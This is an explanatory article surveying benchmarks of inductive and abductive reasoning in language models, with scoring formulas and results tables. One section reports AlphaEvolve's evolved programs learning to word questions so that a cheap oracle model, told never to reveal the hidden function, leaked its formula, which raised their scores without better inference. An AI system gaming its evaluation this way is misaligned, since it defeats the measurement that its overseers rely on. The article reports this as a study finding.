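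In March 2026 the leaderboard that Wei and colleagues maintain still listed only the original 18 models, none newer than early 2025. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of later progress. It tested 19 models on 96 hidden systems, including algorithms, circuits and ciphers. The models chose 10 or 20 inputs and then predicted the outputs for new ones. OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring over 70 per cent on most of the easy systems and about 40 per cent on most of the hard ones. Yin and colleagues found that all the models were poor at planning their queries and adapting them to the answers, which fits o3-mini's small gain from extra queries.

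*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on hardware. An agent sends signals to the pins of a hidden circuit, watches the outputs and has up to six hours to build a replacement. Across six models and 18 circuits, 15.7 per cent of attempts passed every hidden test. On a scale where the original circuit scores 1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each averaged about 0.47 when the pins had no meaningful names, while GLM-5.3 averaged less than 0.01. Telling the agents what the circuit and its pins were for raised the average share of tests passed from 28.3 to 31.8 per cent but did not change the share of attempts that passed every test. The circuits have up to 648,000 components, so these scores depend on engineering skill as well as induction.

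### Choosing the query that tells the most

In CodeARC, the model decides for itself which inputs to try. Chan and Cotterell replace that judgement with a calculation:

1. A language model reads the starting examples and writes 64 candidate programs. The probability it assigns to each program serves as the prior.
2. The method runs every candidate on a fixed sample of 64 inputs and puts candidates with identical outputs into the same class.
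3. It works out which input in the sample should reveal the most about the right class, and asks for the hidden function's output on that input.
4. It discards every candidate that contradicts the answer. If too few remain, the language model writes new ones.
5. It stops when one class holds more than half of the remaining weight, and returns a program from that class.

Suppose four rules that fit the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 remain, each with a weight of one quarter. Q is the earlier trick polynomial with its sixth term set to 32.

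| Rule | Sixth term | Seventh term | Eighth term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Regions, no three chords meeting at a point | 31 | 57 | 99 |
| Regions, points evenly spaced | 30 | 57 | 88 |
| Q with A = 32 | 32 | 63 | 120 |
| Expected information | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 2 bits |

The expected information from a question is the entropy of the predicted answers, −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where p(y) is the total weight of the rules that predict answer y. Asking for the next term would leave doubling and Q tied half the time, while asking for the eighth term settles which rule is correct in one question.

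### Equivalence on a finite sample

Because the method compares programs only on a sample of N inputs, two programs in the same class may still differ elsewhere. Chan and Cotterell bound the damage. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample, every program f in the hidden function's class satisfies

error(f) ≤ [ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / N,

where p(f) is the program's prior probability and error(f) is the chance that it gives a wrong output on an input drawn from the same distribution as the sample. The reasoning is that a program with error ε agrees with the hidden function on all N inputs with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−Nε). Improbable programs get a looser bound because there can be so many of them.

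For a program with prior probability 1/1024 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 6.9 + 3.0 = 9.9. A sample of 64 inputs then guarantees only that the error is below about 16 per cent, and a sample of 1,000 lowers that bound to about 1 per cent. The guarantee doesn't cover kinds of input that the distribution rarely produces, which are the ones a differential tester may try.

*Choose, Don't Label* (2026) examined earlier methods that ask questions until the remaining candidate programs agree on a finite set of inputs, then return one of those programs at random. On text and data-format tasks, the two methods tested returned a program that was not truly equivalent to the intended one about a quarter of the time.

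### How many queries are enough

Let p now be the prior weight of the hidden function's whole class after the starting examples, and suppose it is at most 1/2. Let γ be a number of bits that every answer is sure to carry, even if the most probable answer comes back. If the most probable answer to each query has a probability of at most 1/2, for example, then γ = 1. The number of queries T before the method stops is at most

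T ≤ ⌊(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1,

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Each answer multiplies the weight of the correct class by at least 2^γ, because the classes it eliminates give up their weight to the survivors. With p = 1/1024 and γ = 1, the weight at least doubles each time. Nine answers bring it to at least 1/2, and the method needs more than 1/2, so it stops after ten queries at most. If each answer is sure to carry only half a bit, the limit is 19. A hidden function a thousand times less probable, with p = 1/2^20, needs at most 20 queries at one bit each.

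Random testing takes many more queries. An examinee would need the hidden function's output on 299 random inputs to be 95 per cent sure of catching a program that is wrong on one input in a hundred. Chan and Cotterell's method also needs a large sample for that level of precision, but it mostly runs its own candidates on the sample and queries the oracle on only a few of the inputs.

The bound limits the number of queries but does not guarantee the right answer. The method returns a wrong class whenever one fits every answer received and has a larger prior weight than the correct class. If the language model is given 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and puts 60 per cent of its weight on doubling, the method returns doubling without making any queries, even if the hidden rule counts chord regions.

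### Gains on CodeARC and an overconfident prior

Chan and Cotterell tried the method on CodeARC with names hidden, using six small open models. They compared it with CodeARC's own agent, in which the same model chooses its queries unaided. These are the results with ten starting examples.

| Model | Solved by CodeARC agent | Solved by new method | Pairs seen by CodeARC agent | Pairs seen by new method |
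|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.5% | 17.6% | 27.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.2% | 27.3% | 26.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 32.2% | 27.9 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.9% | 41.5% | 18.8 | 19.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 11.3% | 33.2% | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| Ministral 8B | 26.4% | 22.6% | 22.9 | 23.7 |

Five of the six models improved with the new method, Olmo 3 by 22 percentage points, even though the method, unlike the CodeARC agent, could not use the oracle's two checks. Nobody has shown that a frontier model would gain as much. The method needs the probability that the model assigns to each program, which companies with closed models may not reveal.

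Choosing informative queries accounts for little of the gain in accuracy. When Chan and Cotterell picked the queries at random and kept everything else the same, the share of items solved hardly changed, and Qwen2.5-32B did slightly better with random queries. The informative queries guaranteed about twice as many bits but saved only about one example per item. Most of the improvement seems to come from writing many candidate programs and eliminating them systematically.

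The main obstacle is the model's prior. With one starting example, between 34 and 63 per cent of runs, depending on the model, settled on a wrong program. In another 13 to 49 per cent, none of the programs the model wrote fitted the answers. Almost no run used up its query budget. The class the model favoured at the start was right far less often than its weight implied, so the method often stopped while the correct rule still had a low probability or was missing from the candidates. An examiner who knows how often a generator draws each program can score answers to fixed data against those frequencies, but a language model's prior is only a guess about what somebody is likely to have hidden. Chan and Cotterell add that the same prior might be better calibrated for programs that people find plausible than for CodeARC's functions.

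### Examples chosen by a teacher

If examinees choose their examples badly, someone who knows the rule could choose for them. In *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026) asked 39 people to teach a computer six simple operations on lists, such as finding the last element or checking whether a list is sorted. Each person could give up to ten examples per operation and got no feedback. The researchers trained five program-learning systems on each set of examples and counted only the best result.

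Even so, people's examples often also fit a program other than the intended one. One participant tried to teach "last element" with two lists of four numbers, and a system learned "fourth element". Another gave three sorted lists that began with 0 or 1 and an unsorted one that began with 3, and a system learned that a list is sorted if its first element is less than 2. For the sorting task, only 3 of the 25 participants with a computing background, and none of the other 14, gave examples that led to a perfect program. Randomly generated examples did at least as well as people's, and clearly better when the systems were given only two examples.

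An expert's examples led to a perfect program for all six operations, usually with fewer examples than the participants gave. For "last element", one list of six numbers was enough, because "sixth element" takes longer to express in the systems' language than "last element". The expert knew how the systems worked and could predict which competing programs would be simpler in that language.

Machine teaching is the study of such minimal sets, and Jaimovitch-López and colleagues searched for them in 2021. The smallest set that identifies a concept depends on the order in which the learner considers hypotheses. To teach the chord rule to a learner that prefers the shortest Python program, the teacher must include the sixth term or a later one, since the first five also fit doubling. A learner whose language has a built-in command for chord regions might not need such a term, but would need one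 to learn doubling. A teacher can reduce the number of examples, but the smallest set still depends on the reference machine. When designing a test, searching for other rules that fit the examples is a better way to check that they are clear than relying on a person's judgment.

### An oracle that gave the function away

A solver that can query an oracle may also find ways to exploit it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a guessing game for AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best-scoring versions. The evolved program had to identify hidden mathematical functions, from straight lines to elaborate compositions. It earned 1,000 units for each correct guess, lost 1 unit each time it looked up the function's value at a point, and lost 10 for each question in words to a language model that knew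 the function. The game ended after five wrong guesses.

At first the programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic or a polynomial. They passed the answers, along with a few values, to a second language model that had not been given the function, and had it write code to search for the exact formula. But scoring one program took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the researchers used a very cheap model as the oracle. They instructed it never to reveal the function, but some phrasings still drew replies that contained the formula. For example, when asked whether the hidden function was periodic, the model might begin by remarking that this was easy to settle for 1/(x+6). The best programs then became quicker at provoking such leaks. Their scores rose because a leaked formula took 10 units to obtain and was worth 1,000, while their ability to infer a function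 from data need not have improved.

The researchers then allowed the oracle to answer only yes or no and counted any other reply as yes. Each answer therefore carried at most one bit, too little to contain a formula. But the cheap model often answered wrongly, especially about complicated functions. The programs still beat versions that could only look up values, though less reliably than the researchers had hoped. A false answer would do even more harm to Chan and Cotterell's method, which gives zero weight to any program that contradicts an answer, so it would permanently discard the hidden function.

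CodeARC avoids both faults in its ordinary queries by running the hidden function and returning only the output. ChiProgramBench also keeps the hidden circuit on a separate system, which the agent can reach only through the circuit's pins. For a task whose circuit performs the Camellia cipher, Gou and colleagues removed the ordinary encryption software from the agent's machine, because an agent that recognised the cipher could have used that software as a second oracle.

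## InAbHyD and HypoSpace: crediting more than one hypothesis

When several programs fit the data, a CodeARC examinee can ask for more data. InAbHyD and HypoSpace keep the data fixed. InAbHyD gives the most credit for the most economical explanation, while HypoSpace requires the examinee to give every valid one. Their hypotheses are logical statements, graphs, stacks of blocks and formulas instead of general programs, but several can still fit the same data.

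### Invented worlds with missing facts

Sun and Saparov (2025) introduced InAbHyD in *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor*, named after the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. Each item describes a world of invented kinds, such as dalpists and gergits, so knowledge of real animals doesn't help. The kinds form a tree in which, for example, storpists might be a type of gergit and gergits a type of dalpist. The generator gives the kinds members and properties, withholds some of these facts, and shows observations that follow from the complete set. The examinee has to supply the missing facts.

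The missing fact may be a property of a kind ("dalpists are rainy"), a link between two kinds ("dalpists are rompuses") or the kind an individual belongs to ("Pamela is a gergit"). Induction means inferring a general rule from cases, and abduction means inferring a particular fact because it would explain what was observed.

In a shortened version of one item, gergits are dalpists, gergits are rainy, and dalpists are liquid and brown. The observations are that Pamela is rainy, liquid and brown. All three follow if Pamela is a gergit. They also follow if Pamela is a dalpist and, separately, is rainy.

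The benchmark has three scores:

- Weak accuracy asks whether the hypotheses, together with the given facts, explain every observation.
- Strong accuracy asks whether they are exactly the facts that the generator withheld.
- Quality compares how much work each hypothesis does with how much the withheld facts do.

If n(h) is the number of observations that hypothesis h helps to explain, H is the examinee's set of hypotheses and H* is the generator's, then

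quality = [average of n(h) over H] / [average of n(h) over H*].

"Pamela is a gergit" explains three observations, so the denominator is 3. In the second explanation, "Pamela is a dalpist" explains two observations and "Pamela is rainy" explains one. The average is 1.5, so the quality is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5.

| Explanation | Weak accuracy | Strong accuracy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pamela is a gergit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
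| Pamela is a dalpist; Pamela is rainy | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Pamela is rainy; Pamela is liquid; Pamela is brown | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The last row only repeats the observations, like a program that prints its data. Sun and Saparov accept this as technically valid but count it as low in quality, because each statement explains only itself.

### When the economical answer is not unique

In items with one missing property, the property belongs to the kind at the top of the tree. One observation is about an individual described only as a member of that kind, so no narrower rule can explain every observation. For example, suppose Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, Jerry is described only as a dalpist (the top kind), and all three are rainy. The rule "rompuses are rainy" would leave Pamela and Jerry unexplained.

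Items with several missing facts lack this protection, because the properties can belong to kinds lower in the hierarchy. In one published example, Nicole, Sharon and Raymond are gergits and all three are moderate. The expected answer is "every gergit is moderate". But gergits are dalpists, and the item mentions no dalpist who is not moderate, so "every dalpist is moderate" also explains all three observations with one hypothesis. The two answers have the same quality, but only the first matches the generator's. The narrower rule claims less about unseen cases, which is a good reason to prefer it, but the benchmark's measure of economy doesn't favor it. The C-test would have rejected an item with such a tie.

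### InAbHyD results

When one fact was missing and the tree had a single level, every model scored above 80 per cent on both kinds of accuracy. Scores fell as the tree grew taller, more on some tasks than on others. With four levels, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B still scored nearly 50 per cent on weak accuracy when the task was to identify an individual's kind, but only about 10 per cent when the task was to link two kinds.

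Items with several missing facts were much harder. Accuracy fell from above 80 per cent with one level to below 50 with two for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of facts to find rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. Sun and Saparov attribute this partly to hypotheses that work only in combination. In the example with the gergits, Amy is a rompus because she is a porpor, porpors are dalpists, and dalpists are rompuses. The first and last facts are missing, and neither alone explains why Amy is a rompus.

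With four levels, an item gives on average 47 facts and 20 observations, and the examinee must find 6.6 missing facts. All the models had a weak accuracy of at least 20 per cent on these items, but their strong accuracy and quality were extremely low. An examinee that repeated the 20 observations would have had perfect weak accuracy and a quality of about a third. The models' low weak accuracy therefore comes from failed attempts to generalise, for instance by reversing "all cats are mammals". Across trees of all heights, the most common error was to add hypotheses that the tree made unnecessary, such as stating that both gompers and dropants are rainy when every dropant is a gomper.

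Examples in the prompt helped only if they resembled the question. Eight solved examples with step-by-step proofs and trees as tall as the question's raised strong accuracy and quality on trees of three and four levels. Eight examples with a single missing fact and a one-level tree made no significant difference. The models may have learned from the taller examples how to move up and down a tree, as Sun and Saparov suggest, but those examples also showed what a complete, economical answer looks like.

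A later version of the paper added OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and GPT-5.4, which did consistently better than Llama 3 70B. On short trees their weak accuracy was often nearly perfect. Their strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the trees grew, so even these models were better at finding an explanation than at finding the intended one.

### Listing every valid hypothesis

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses three domains small enough for a computer to list every possible hypothesis and keep those that fit the observations.

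In the causal domain, a hypothesis is a set of arrows between labelled nodes, with no loops. Disturbing a node affects every node reachable from it along the arrows. Suppose disturbing A affects B and C, disturbing B affects only C, and disturbing C affects neither A nor B. Then there must be arrows from A to B and from B to C. A direct arrow from A to C is optional, because A already affects C through B. So exactly two graphs are valid, even though the examinee has seen the effect of disturbing every node.

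In the second domain, the examinee sees from above which cells of a grid contain blocks and proposes how high each stack is. Blocks cannot float, so with three occupied cells and a maximum height of three, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 valid arrangements.

In the third domain, the examinee sees how one or more combinations of two yes-or-no parental traits affect the offspring, and proposes logical formulas that would produce those results. The benchmark limits the formulas' operators and depth.

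The examinee makes N proposals, where N is usually the number of valid hypotheses M. The benchmark then calculates

validity = valid proposals / N,

uniqueness = distinct proposals / N,

recovery = distinct valid proposals / M.

Recovery is the coverage score. A model that proposes the chain from A to B to C twice scores 100 per cent on validity but 50 per cent on both uniqueness and recovery. Uniqueness also counts wrong proposals, so a model can score well on it by making many different mistakes.

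### HypoSpace results by model and domain

These are the average percentages at the hardest of the three original levels in each domain. All seven models were released by August 2025.

| Model | Causal graphs: valid | Causal graphs: recovered | Blocks: valid | Blocks: recovered | Formulas: valid | Formulas: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 65.1 | 48.0 |
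| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 95.1 | 52.2 | 47.4 |
| Grok 4 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.2 | 79.5 | 99.0 | 85.2 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59.3 | 51.1 | 62.3 | 48.7 | 36.9 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | 72.8 | 6.7 | 19.4 | 14.3 | 68.1 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.4 | 2.3 | 10.5 | 6.0 | 66.6 | 11.0 |

GPT-4o's results on causal graphs show why the scores need to be separate. Nearly three quarters of its proposals were valid, but it kept repeating the same few and found only 6.7 per cent of the possible graphs.

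Since three models were close to perfect on graphs and blocks, Chen and colleagues tested them on larger sets, with 160 valid graphs and 125 valid block arrangements. Every proposal was still valid, but recovery fell. On graphs, it fell to 71.2 per cent for GPT-5, 72.4 for Gemini and 57.7 for Grok. On blocks, it fell to 75.2 per cent for GPT-5, 64.8 for Gemini and 79.2 for Grok.

Chen and colleagues explain such losses with a simple bound. Suppose a model puts a share α of its probability on K favourite hypotheses and draws N proposals independently. It can find at most K favourites, and on average at most N(1 − α) of its draws fall outside them, so

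expected recovery ≤ [K + N(1 − α)] / M.

With 160 valid hypotheses, 20 favourites and α = 0.9, 160 draws would on average recover at most (20 + 16)/160, or 22.5 per cent, of the hypotheses.

The experiments don't quite match this assumption. A model that chose independently and with equal probability among 160 valid graphs would recover only about 63 per cent of them in 160 draws, because some draws would be repeats. GPT-5 did better than that, and its near-perfect scores on the smaller sets would be practically impossible with independent draws. According to the paper's task description, the model receives its earlier proposals along with the observations, so the results also depend on whether it can keep track of a long list and work out what is missing.

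### The missing complex formulas

At the hardest level of the formula domain, none of the seven models recovered any valid formula with four or five operators. GPT-5 found 68 per cent of the valid formulas with three or fewer. Making the models' output more random did not reliably help, nor did tripling the number of proposals, which lowered Gemini's recovery from about 47 to 37 per cent.

Asking separately for formulas with no operators, one operator, two and so on had mixed effects. Grok's recovery of the complex formulas rose from zero to 17.2 per cent, but GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 lost more among the simple formulas than they gained among the complex ones. The method also divided the proposals according to how many valid formulas there were with each number of operators, which an examinee would not normally know.

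The missing formulas may not matter much. The benchmark merges formulas that differ only in trivial ways, such as "x and y" and "y and x", but it counts "x" and "x and (x or y)" as different, although they give the same answer for every input. In one test with a single observation, the set contained 40 valid formulas. Two yes-or-no inputs have only four combinations, and once the output for one of them is fixed, only 2³ = 8 functions remain. At least 32 of the 40 formulas therefore duplicated the behaviour of others. Equivalent formulas might stand for different biological mechanisms, but no observation of these inputs and outputs could distinguish them. In the causal domain, by contrast, an experimenter could test for a direct arrow from A to C by holding B fixed while disturbing A.

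Chen and colleagues also used published data on whether yeast survived when researchers disabled one or two of six genes. The hypotheses were logical rules that fitted these outcomes. GPT-5 and Grok recovered all the valid hypotheses, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini recovered 85.7 per cent, and the other three models proposed none. The paper describes more than 100 hypotheses as consistent with the observations, but nearly all the scores are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the models had only seven to find. A set of seven is too small to show whether the strongest models' coverage also collapses on real data.

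### One item, two rankings

InAbHyD penalises extra hypotheses, while HypoSpace rewards them if each is valid and new. Scoring the item about Pamela with both methods shows the difference. If an explanation may contain only statements about her, and dropping any of them would leave an observation unexplained, then the three rows of the earlier table are the complete set of explanations.

Suppose each examinee makes three attempts:

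| Attempts | Average quality | Strong accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pamela is a gergit" every time | 1.00 | 100% | 33% |
| Each of the three explanations once | 0.61 | 33% | 100% |
| The second explanation once and the third twice | 0.39 | 0% | 67% |

The first examinee is perfect by InAbHyD's standard but recovers only a third of the explanations. The third examinee recovers two thirds of them without ever finding the best one.

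Either skill can be useful. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* argues that scientists benefit from several good alternatives when checking a hypothesis is expensive and the results are noisy. Neither benchmark quite measures the ability to produce such a set. InAbHyD gives no credit for a second-best explanation offered alongside the best, and HypoSpace gives a needlessly elaborate formula as much credit as a short one. A score could count every valid hypothesis but give longer ones less weight, although whether shorter hypotheses are more likely to be true is a separate question.

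### Why the spaces stay small

Calculating recovery in HypoSpace requires knowing how many valid hypotheses exist. There are 543 loop-free graphs on four labelled nodes, about 3.8 million on six and about 4 × 10^18 on ten. Checking every graph is easy for six nodes but impractical for ten. When the examiner can list all the valid hypotheses with a short program, an examinee that can run code could write the same program and recover them all. The examiner would then lose the advantage that a problem's generator usually has over the examinee.

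The number of valid block arrangements is the maximum height raised to the power of the number of occupied cells, so it can be calculated without listing the arrangements. Larger items would therefore be easy to score, but solving them would require longer lists without requiring any new ideas.

InAbHyD doesn't need to list every explanation, because its generator chooses which facts to withhold. It can build taller trees with little computation. But the withheld facts may not be the most economical explanation. The restricted language of kinds and properties makes it plausible that they are, though the tie between gergits and dalpists shows that this can fail even there. In a language that can express arbitrary programs, the examiner would face the same computationally demanding search for shorter explanations as the C-test's designers.

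An examiner could do without a complete list by counting the distinct valid hypotheses an examinee finds and not dividing by the total. This would work for comparing examinees on graphs with ten nodes, but with unrestricted programs it would reward padding. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, an examinee could submit the trick polynomial Q with a sixth term of 1, then 2, then 3, and so on without limit, earning credit each time.

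## C-test ONE: sequences certified beyond current models

The original C-test had to enumerate programs, which limited how hard its items could be. In October 2026, Hernández-Orallo published a successor, C-test ONE, that uses language models instead. The models write the rules, look for rival rules and estimate how hard each sequence is. The aim is to produce sequences that no current model can solve and to quantify their difficulty in advance.

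### A language model as the reference machine

In C-test ONE, a program is a description in plain English, and the reference machine is a language model that follows it. The main one is Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters. At each step it picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so the same description always gives the same output.

The model also measures the length of a description. If the description s follows a text t, its cost in bits is

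c(s | t) = −Σ log₂ P(sᵢ | t, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each token after everything before it. As when a language model compresses data, predictable text takes few bits, so familiar wording is cheap even when it is longer. After the same five terms of one item, the phrase "months of the year" costs 26.4 bits and "nth month" costs 38.4.

The difficulty of an item is a version of Levin complexity:

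Kt(y | x) = min { c(p | x) + log₂ τ(p, x) : M(p, x) = y }.

Here x stands for the visible terms, y for the terms that follow and p for a description. M(p, x) is the model's answer given the description and the visible terms, and τ is the number of tokens it generates, including its reasoning. If the model can continue a sequence without help, the description is empty and adds nothing to the difficulty. For example, the counting numbers (1, 2, 3, ...) have a difficulty of 9 bits, all from the few hundred tokens that Qwen3-14B generated.

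All the information stored in the model counts as part of the machine. "The kings and queens of England" is a short program for a long list, because a capable model can produce the list from that phrase. On the toy computer of the original C-test, a program would have to contain every name.

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* takes the opposite approach.

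This 2026 paper uses a machine small enough to enumerate completely, so the probabilities for the next output can be calculated exactly. A language model sees examples one at a time, and its score is the distance between its predictions and those probabilities. A gap does not necessarily mean the model reasons poorly, because it may start from different assumptions about which programs are likely.

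### How the test builds an item

Each item goes through five stages:

1. Generation. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gets a theme, such as chess openings, and a target number of facts to recall and operations to carry out. It writes a rule in English and the sequence that follows from it.
2. Validation. The same model follows the rule again without seeing its earlier work. The item survives only if two rounds of three runs give the same sequence, with at least two runs agreeing in each round.
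3. Rival check. The model restates the rule in about eight other ways. For several lengths of the visible part, it also writes six rivals that fit the visible terms but differ at the next one. Three mechanical rivals join them at every length: repeat the visible terms, repeat the last term, or continue with a constant.
4. Certification. The reference machine sees the visible terms together with a description or a hint, and must produce up to 20 further terms. The cheapest description that works sets the item's difficulty. If none works, the item is not certified.
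5. Evaluation. An examinee sees only the visible terms and must give the next five. It gets three attempts, and an attempt counts only if all five terms are right.

A rival blocks an item if its description is at most K + δ bits long, where K is the length of the shortest description found for the whole sequence. The tolerance δ is the fewest bits needed to add an exception to a rule, which is 20.6 bits for Qwen3-14B. This tolerance is meant to keep rivals of the form "the same rule, except at the next term" from blocking every item.

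Showing more terms helps because a rival that lists them becomes longer. If a list of L terms costs c₀ + βL bits, it stops blocking the item when

L > (K + δ − c₀) / β.

One item begins b hook, e hook, j hook, h hook. To get the nth letter, the rule adds up the digits of n² and counts that many letters on from a. Listing L terms takes 105.7 + 3.95L bits, which exceeds the limit K + δ of 174.1 bits only when L is at least 18, so the item needs at least 18 visible terms. Examinees see 27 because the pipeline tests only a few lengths.

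The rival check calculates each program's complexity without giving the reference machine the visible terms as input. If the machine had them, the program "repeat the input forever" would have almost no complexity for any sequence, and no item would pass. The difficulty calculation does give the machine the visible terms, because the examinee has them too.

The examinee has to work out the rule from the visible terms. Certification shows only that a weaker model can get from some description to the key, so it does not establish that anyone could do this.

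Hernández-Orallo estimates that 100 valid items would take about 130 hours on one small graphics processor for three reference machines, plus about $140 for calls to Gemini.

### Stars, tastes and weekdays

Item 0123 alternates between Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week. It begins 1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday. The three lists have 3, 5 and 7 entries, so the sequence repeats only after 105 groups of three.

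The shortest description of the whole sequence is a one-sentence instruction to alternate the three lists, which takes 131.5 bits. With the tolerance of 20.6 bits, any rival description of 152.1 bits or less blocks the item. After five terms, all three mechanical rivals block it, at 135.7, 138.9 and 148.2 bits. After 13 terms, the shortest rival is 165.0 bits long, so the item passes.

Those 13 terms end with bitter, thursday, 2 stars. They have shown four tastes, and the next term should be the fifth, umami. Qwen3-14B needed help to find it:

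| Hint | Cost in bits | Tokens used | Next 20 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5,820 | Wrong |
| "basic tastes" | 30.8 | 3,723 | Wrong |
| "5 basic tastes" | 31.6 | 1,184 | Right |
| "The 5 basic tastes" | 39.5 | 3,136 | Right |

In both failed runs, the model continued the stars and days correctly but went back to sweet after four tastes. Including the number 5 corrected this and added less than one bit. The item's difficulty is therefore 31.6 + log₂ 1,184 = 31.6 + 10.2 = 41.8 bits.

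The correct answer was "umami, friday, 3 stars, sweet, saturday", and the examinees gave it in 14 of their 36 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were right every time. The most common wrong answer was "sweet, friday, 3 stars, sour, saturday", which again uses only four tastes.

That answer is easier to defend than its mark suggests, since many older books list only four basic tastes. Gemini proposed a four-taste rival, but its wording took more than 165 bits. Adding the word "four" to the shortest description of the intended rule would probably add far fewer bits than the tolerance of 20.6, and a rival worded that way would have blocked the item at 13 terms. The pipeline requests several restatements of the intended rule but doesn't request any for its rivals, so a rival can fail to block an item merely because its wording is long.

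### Results for twelve models

Gemini generated 151 items, and 107 passed validation. The remaining stages depend on the reference machine, and Hernández-Orallo repeated them with a smaller Qwen model and with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The last column gives the rank correlation between an item's difficulty and the examinees' success on it, which would be −1 if success always fell as difficulty rose.

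| Reference machine | Unquestionable | Certified | Hardest certified item | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71 | 51 | 380 bits | −0.79 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 80 | 38 | 187 bits | −0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 32 | 190 bits | −0.53 |

Under Qwen3-14B, success fell steadily from the easiest items to the hardest:

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success, all twelve examinees | Success, six strongest |
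|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

This is good evidence that the scale tracks difficulty for language models. The scale covers a much wider range than the eight levels of the original C-test, and it was calculated without the twelve examinees' results.

For each examinee, Hernández-Orallo fitted a smooth curve of success against difficulty and defined ability as the difficulty at which the curve crosses one half. The next table gives the difficulty at which the curve falls to one third. The scores cover the 71 unquestionable items, with 213 attempts per examinee, and the curves use the 51 certified items.

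| Examinee | All five terms right | Fitted success falls to one third | Attempts without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 190 bits | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, with fallback | 57.3% | 182 bits | 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.3% | 171 bits | 1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 54.0% | 168 bits | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with fallback | 52.1% | 165 bits | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with fallback | 47.4% | 161 bits | 56 |
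| GPT-5 nano | 38.0% | 131 bits | 73 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 37.6% | 123 bits | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.9% | 105 bits | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.0% | 94 bits | 0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8.9% | 10 bits | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 11 bits | 0 |

The examiner is therefore weak at only some stages. Qwen3-14B is a small model, but Gemini 3.6 Flash, which wrote and validated the items, scored only about five points below the best examinee.

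The abilities agree fairly well with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. For the ten examinees in the index, the correlation is 0.87 and the rank correlation is 0.76. With so few models, the 95 per cent interval for the first figure is wide, from 0.53 to 0.97.

### Three machines, three sets of difficulties

The examinees rank almost identically on all three reference machines, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. Their measured abilities are also nearly proportional across machines. For example, abilities measured with Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B. Hernández-Orallo takes this as a sign that bits are a ratio scale, like kelvin for temperature, on which zero has a meaning and one examinee can be twice as able as another.

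The agreement between rankings is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three calculations use the same examinees' answers to overlapping sets of items. An examinee that solves more items will usually rank higher, whatever the exact difficulties of the items are.

The difficulty figures from different models differ far more on individual items. One sequence, 2, 6, 10, 13, 17, 19, is the running total of the units of prayer in the five daily prayers of Islam. Its difficulty is 12 bits for Qwen3-14B, which continued it without help, and 103 bits for Phi-4-reasoning, which needed a hint. For a sequence that alternates between numbers and polygons (one, triangle, two, quadrilateral), the difficulty is 97 bits for Qwen3-14B and 12 for Phi-4-reasoning. If each bit stands for a doubling of effort, the 91-bit gap on the prayer sequence is a factor of more than 10^27.

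Taking the lowest figure from the three machines removes some of these oddities. This gives 62 certified items, and the correlation with success is again −0.79. But only Qwen3-14B certified any of the ten items above 190 bits, so the hardest part of the scale can't be checked against the other two.

On 28 items that both Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning had certified, each reference machine's difficulties predicted its own answers better than the other machine's difficulties did, but the two sets predicted the twelve examinees' answers almost equally well. This is a sound reason to leave the reference machines out of the ranking.

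### What the difficulty formula adds

Simpler measures predict success nearly as well as the full formula. These are the rank correlations for the 51 items certified under Qwen3-14B:

| Measure | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Full difficulty, Kt | −0.79 |
| Cost of the best description, without the time term | −0.78 |
| Length in characters of the shortest full description | −0.70 |
| Cost of a description of the whole sequence | −0.69 |
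| Cost of the visible terms themselves | −0.68 |
| Number of steps requested from Gemini | −0.65 |

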